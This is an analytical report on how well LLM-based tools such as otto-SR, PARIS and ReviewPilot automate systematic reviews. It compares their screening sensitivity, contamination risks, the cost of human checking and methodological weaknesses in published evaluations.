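For screening, the reference standard was the original reviewers' decisions after reading the full texts. For extraction and risk of bias, assessors who didn't know where each answer came from re-judged the original reviewers' work.

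In the 12 Cochrane reviews, otto-SR wrongly excluded a median of 0 studies per review (interquartile range 0 to 0.25). If the quartiles were calculated in the usual way, it wrongly excluded no studies in nine reviews and at least one in each of the other three. In the new meta-analyses, a result became statistically significant in two reviews and lost significance in one.

UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR*, a page for health librarians, lists the models as GPT-4.1 for screening and o3-mini for extraction, both from early 2025. Newer models might do better, but recent screening tests give little reason to assume so.

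#### The human comparators

The "graduate-level" researchers in the first two phases had a sensitivity of 81.7%, which is low. In the 2020 trial of abstract screening, one person found 86.6% of relevant studies and two people found 97.5%. Elicit, a competitor, reports 98% sensitivity for two human reviewers at the full-text stage. If the 81.7% covers both screening stages, however, a sensitivity of only about 90% at each stage would produce it.

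The graduates also had to reproduce decisions made by other teams, who may have relied on conventions they never wrote down. otto-SR had the same handicap and still matched those decisions better, which counts in its favour. But the abstract for Cao's May 2026 conference presentation described the comparison as one with "traditional dual human workflows", in which the screeners usually belong to the team that wrote the criteria.

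Human accuracy on extraction, 79.7%, is also well below the 89.0% for people working alone in Gartlehner and colleagues' six reviews, though the two studies may have counted errors differently. Lin and Yeh (2026), who describe a rival system in *meta-pipe*, point out that otto-SR's evaluation used an LLM judge. A judge that prefers answers worded like its own could widen the gap between otto-SR and people.

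The risk-of-bias result is the hardest to interpret because AC2 can be high even when a system misses high-risk studies, and the abstract doesn't report how many high-risk studies otto-SR found.

#### Training on published reviews

Contamination may have inflated otto-SR's scores, because its test reviews were already public and the models may have been trained on their lists of included trials.

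Older models were poor at recalling such lists. *PARIS* (Cruz, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 study in which GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Bard tried to reproduce the reference lists of 11 published reviews, and none recalled more than 13.7% of the references. This is only weak reassurance, because recognising a title is easier than recalling it. A better check would compare a model's sensitivity on reviews published before and after its training data ended, but Cao and colleagues' abstract reports no such comparison.

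Contamination can't easily explain the 50 additional studies for the Cochrane reviews, because a model that only copied the published lists would have left them out.

#### What changed in the Cochrane reviews

otto-SR both reproduced and updated the Cochrane reviews, so the 50 studies added in the rise from 64 to 114 can include newer trials as well as any the Cochrane authors overlooked. otto-SR's *Automating Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, a web page that reproduces the first version's abstract, gives a median of two eligible studies per review that the original authors had probably missed.

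Similarly, the three changes in statistical significance don't show that the original conclusions were wrong. Adding a few recent trials can move a p-value from 0.06 to 0.04 while the estimated effect hardly changes. Judging whether a reader should now act differently would require the old and new effect estimates, with their confidence intervals and certainty ratings.

People also did more of this work than the first abstract suggested when it concluded that language models can "autonomously" conduct and update reviews. According to the paper's latest version, two people reviewed every discrepancy and verified the screening and extraction results behind the meta-analyses. If otto-SR's specificity was still 97.9% on the 146,276 Cochrane records, it would have passed about 3,000 ineligible ones, or 27 for every eligible study, and someone would have had to remove them.

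The checking also focused mainly on disagreements. If otto-SR and the Cochrane authors misread a table in the same way, there would be no discrepancy to review.

The widely repeated claim that otto-SR did 12 work-years of reviewing in two days needs similar caution. *Why can’t epidemiology be automated (yet)?* notes that the claim assumes one year per review. That year covers the protocol, search, analysis and writing as well as the tasks otto-SR performed. The latest otto-SR abstract no longer contains the claim.

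#### Critiques and replication

Justin Clark, who led the 2025 review of generative AI in evidence synthesis, told *Nature* that the first version of otto-SR "only does two of the big tasks of a review" (Price, 2025, *AI Slashes Time to Produce Gold-Standard Medical Reviews*). It didn't design the review, search for studies, assess risk of bias, analyse data or write up the results. The new risk-of-bias phase fills one of these gaps. The lack of a search matters more, because otto-SR starts with records that a user uploads. If the user's search had found 95% of the eligible studies, a screening sensitivity of 96.7% would leave about 92% of them in the review.

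No independent team seems to have replicated otto-SR's results. According to UBC Wiki, the developers had not released the tool to the public as of 2026, so the librarian who compiled the page could not assess it. Slides published by the National Academies show that Cochrane gave otto-SR 7 out of 10 for alignment with RAISE and shortlisted it with eight other tools. It was not one of the two chosen for CESAR, the independent prospective test.

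Even so, otto-SR has better evidence behind it than most similar systems. Lin and Yeh acknowledge that meta-pipe, which carries a review through to GRADE ratings and a finished manuscript, has no comparable validation. Cruz and colleagues describe another system, LUMEN, whose developers report a median cost of $22.65 per review and agreement with published meta-analyses on the direction of 13 outcomes. Agreement on direction is a weak test, because two analyses can both favour a treatment and differ greatly on how much it helps.

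### PARIS

PARIS, from November 2026, automates more steps than otto-SR but has been tested much less rigorously. A coordinating agent in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, directs 15 specialised agents that turn a question into searches, query six sources, screen the records, analyse the collection and draft a manuscript. PARIS produces reviews that map a field and does not attempt meta-analysis.

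A person must decide whether to include borderline papers, whether the collection is adequate, and how to outline the text. The curator agent scores each paper from 0 to 10 and normally accepts those scoring at least 4. Only papers scoring 3, and ambiguous ones scoring 4, go to the person, so a relevant paper scored 2 could be excluded without anyone checking it.

Two of its rules conflict with systematic review. To stop one theme dominating, PARIS caps the number of papers in each:

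cap = 1.5 × accepted papers / number of concepts, rounded up

With 100 accepted papers and five concepts, the cap is 30 papers per concept. If 40 papers belong to one concept, the system moves 10 of them to a separate list, even though they met the criteria. They stay there unless the coordinating agent overrides the cap.

PARIS also grades the collection before writing, and part of the grade is highest when the system includes 30% to 60% of the records it screened. A typical systematic review includes about 1%, so this measure would penalise a thorough search. Cruz and colleagues acknowledge that a collection can score well while missing relevant studies.

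Cruz and colleagues ran PARIS on two topics, AI chatbots in university teaching (100 of 388 records included) and the automation of reviews (123 of 131). Their audits found that retrieval was incomplete, that counts changed as they passed between agents, and that some decisions at the mandatory human checkpoints were unrecorded or delegated. Only an internal reviewer agent judged the finished texts. Cruz and colleagues say they don't claim equivalence with human reviews, and they name independent validation as the next step.

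### ReviewPilot

*ReviewPilot* (October 2026) covers searching, screening, full-text retrieval, extraction and sorting the results into categories. Researchers approve the criteria, the screening guidance and the extraction form before the relevant stage. They can reverse any decision, and the system keeps the original decision with the reason for the change.

ReviewPilot's developers tested its screening on 5,614 records from expert reviews of Lassa, Nipah, SARS and Zika. The experts had included 854 of these records. The developers compared ReviewPilot with a single plain prompt and with AgentSLR, an earlier system for epidemiology. ReviewPilot had the highest macro F1, a score that gives equal weight to included and excluded records, with each of the three language models tested.

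The paper doesn't report sensitivity, but the published figures are enough to calculate it. Macro recall is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so

sensitivity = share of records kept + share of records that are ineligible × (2 × macro recall − 1)

For ReviewPilot with GPT-6 Luna, this is 0.274 + 0.848 × (2 × 0.861 − 1), or 88.6%. The table gives the result for every combination and, in brackets, the share of records kept.

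| Model | Single prompt | AgentSLR | ReviewPilot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Luna | 91.0% (35%) | 89.6% (33%) | 88.6% (27%) |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 95.1% (45%) | 91.4% (33%) | 87.2% (26%) |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 97.4% (54%) | 96.0% (42%) | 91.0% (29%) |

ReviewPilot missed more eligible records than any other method, whichever model it used. It had the best overall scores because it rejected more ineligible records. With GLM-5.3-Flash, it missed about 77 of the 854 eligible records, compared with 22 for the single prompt. A review team would probably prefer the single prompt, even though the team would have to read nearly twice as many papers.

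The developers disclose that they refined the screening procedure using scores from these same records, so even the F1 results may overstate how well it would perform on a new review. Each result also comes from a single run.

ReviewPilot extracted 84% to 85% of the reference values from up to 178 papers, about the same as the single prompt. Its main advantage was in tracing values to the text. It gave a fully correct answer with a quotation that software could locate in the paper for 70% to 71% of fields, compared with 53% to 56% for the single prompt. The system labels a quotation "verified" if the words appear in the paper, whether or not they support the extracted value.

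In two complete runs, ReviewPilot failed to retrieve some of the papers it had selected, a loss that screening tests don't measure. It couldn't retrieve 336 of 1,705 papers (20%) for a review of language models in biomedicine, or 153 of 980 (16%) for one on human–computer interaction. If a system kept 88.6% of the eligible records and then lost 20% of those papers, only about 71% would remain, unless somebody added the missing files by hand. The biomedical search also returned exactly 3,000 records, the maximum allowed from its three sources, so it probably missed further results.

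Researchers reinstated seven wrongly excluded records across the two runs and corrected three extracted values in each run. They inspected only flagged and selected outputs, so we can't calculate an error rate from these counts. In a separate audit of 177 records, ReviewPilot agreed with two human annotators roughly as well as they agreed with each other. However, the annotators belonged to the research team, and the records came from the top of the search results.

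### Whether people catch a model's errors

All these systems depend on a person to correct the model. That person may instead accept a wrong answer because it looks plausible.

In *A Fine-Tuned Large Language Model Workflow to Support Risk of Bias Assessment* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), two clinicians checked a small model's ratings on 161 items from 24 trials without seeing the reference ratings. They could read the source passage, the model's quotation and its explanation.

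| | Wrong ratings from the model | Corrected | Still wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clinician 1 | 42 | 13 | 29 |
| Clinician 2 | 43 | 18 | 25 |

Neither clinician changed a correct rating to a wrong one, so checking only helped. But they left 58% to 69% of the errors in place. They may have deferred to the model, or they might have made the same mistakes unaided. The study can't distinguish these explanations because the clinicians never rated the trials without the model. The items were not hopelessly ambiguous, since the two experts who set the reference standard agreed on 149 of 161 before any discussion. Hiding the model's rating from a random half of the checkers would show how much deference contributed to the missed errors.

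Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026), in *Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, surveyed 63 people after a short session with CoSLR, a review system that requires human approval at several stages. Of these, 22 (35%) said they would trust its summaries and reports without further checking. They were predicting how they would use a system they had just tried, and they might be more careful with a review that had their names on it.

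Language models can make far more omissions than inventions when they help produce reviews. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Systematic Literature Reviews in Metabolic Phenotyping*, a 2026 test of OpenAI's o3-mini, reports that 83 of the model's 164 errors were omissions and 14 were inventions. In Gartlehner and colleagues' study within reviews, human checkers often missed omissions.

*Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (2026) recommends using a model to question decisions that people have already made, which avoids some of these problems. In that study, models flagged human mistakes that could otherwise have caused the review to miss some evidence. The person decides before seeing the model's answer, so they can't defer to it when making the initial decision.

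### What checking costs in time

*How much can we save by applying artificial intelligence in evidence synthesis?* found that 17 of 25 studies of AI tools reported time savings of more than 50%. The savings in practice depend on how much work people still have to do.

ISLaR took 3 seconds per abstract, and the human reviewers took 66. At those rates, 2,900 abstracts take ISLaR about 2.4 hours and one person about 53. If a person then reads every abstract to check the model, the total is about 56 hours, which is longer than one person working alone and about half the combined time of two. The saving over two people comes almost entirely from dropping the second person, not from the model's speed.

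Cochrane's experience has been worse. In Nature's *Why AI can't be trusted to write scientific reviews* (2026), the organisation's editor-in-chief writes that current tools and their operators need long training periods, and that the whole process has so far taken longer than manual work for every review. The article gives no timings, and the training time should matter less once a team has used a tool on several reviews.

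*Ensuring trustworthy AI assisted guideline development for clinical practice* recommends concentrating human checks on borderline studies, main outcomes and risk-of-bias ratings, because rechecking everything would cancel the time saved by using a language model.

The team still needs a rule for deciding whether the sample is good enough, and *Protocol for a core outcome set for pharmacological treatments in hospitalised patients* provides one. Reviewers will check 200 extracted items or 10% of the total, whichever is greater. They will accept the rest if the observed error rate is no more than 5% and the upper end of its 95% confidence interval is no more than 8%. The protocol puts the chance of passing at roughly 80% for a tool with a true error rate of 5%. Such a tool would pass only about half the time, because about half of all samples would have an observed rate above 5%. The rule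 is therefore stricter than its designers intended, which is safer than being too lenient.

### The quality of the evaluations

Two reviews have assessed this literature. Clark and colleagues searched in January 2025 and found 19 studies comparing generative AI with people.

| Task | Error | Median | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Searching | Relevant studies missed | 91% | 68% to 96% |
| Screening | Wrong exclusions | 28% | 1% to 83% |
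| Screening | Wrong inclusions | 10% | 0% to 29% |
| Data extraction | Wrong items | 14% | 4% to 31% |
| Risk of bias | Wrong ratings | 27% | 10% to 56% |

Clark and colleagues concluded that the evidence didn't support using generative AI without human oversight. Their numbers are now mainly of historical interest because the newest model tested was GPT-4o and others were as old as GPT-3. The figures for searching came from only three studies, and most of the comparisons treated the human result as correct.

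Their criticism of the methods is less outdated. Many studies used a single review or a convenience sample. In some, the researchers already knew the right answers or adjusted the prompts during the test to improve the score.

In *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well*, Lai, Sousa-Pinto and colleagues (2026) examined a much larger set of 229 studies, with 440 tests, found by searches up to December 2025. The studies scored an average of 0.52 out of 1 for complete reporting, but only 0.30 for details of the model and 0.12 for information about a protocol. In all but one of the tests (99.8%), the researchers did not report locking the test data before improving their prompts, though some may have done so.

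This safeguard matters because trying many prompts and reporting the best one inflates the score. Suppose a team tries 20 prompts on 100 eligible studies, and each prompt has a true sensitivity of 90%. If the prompts make independent errors, the best will typically score about 95% by luck. The inflation is smaller when the prompts tend to miss the same studies. Another team that adopted the winning prompt would get lower sensitivity than reported on its own records.

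Despite these gaps, the researchers claimed that AI outperformed a comparator in 65% of the tests and was ready for practical use in 47.5%, though they qualified nearly all their claims of readiness. *PRISMA-LLM* (2026) similarly found that, of 118 papers that were wholly positive about language models overall, 52% also reported that the method fell short of at least one reliability standard needed for its role.

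More tests of the same kind would add little. A sound test would fix the prompts and model version in advance, use reviews that were unpublished when the model's training ended, and have independent people re-judge disagreements without knowing which judgments came from the model. A test of a system that claims to produce whole reviews would also have to start from the review question, so that studies lost in the search and in full-text retrieval count against the final result.
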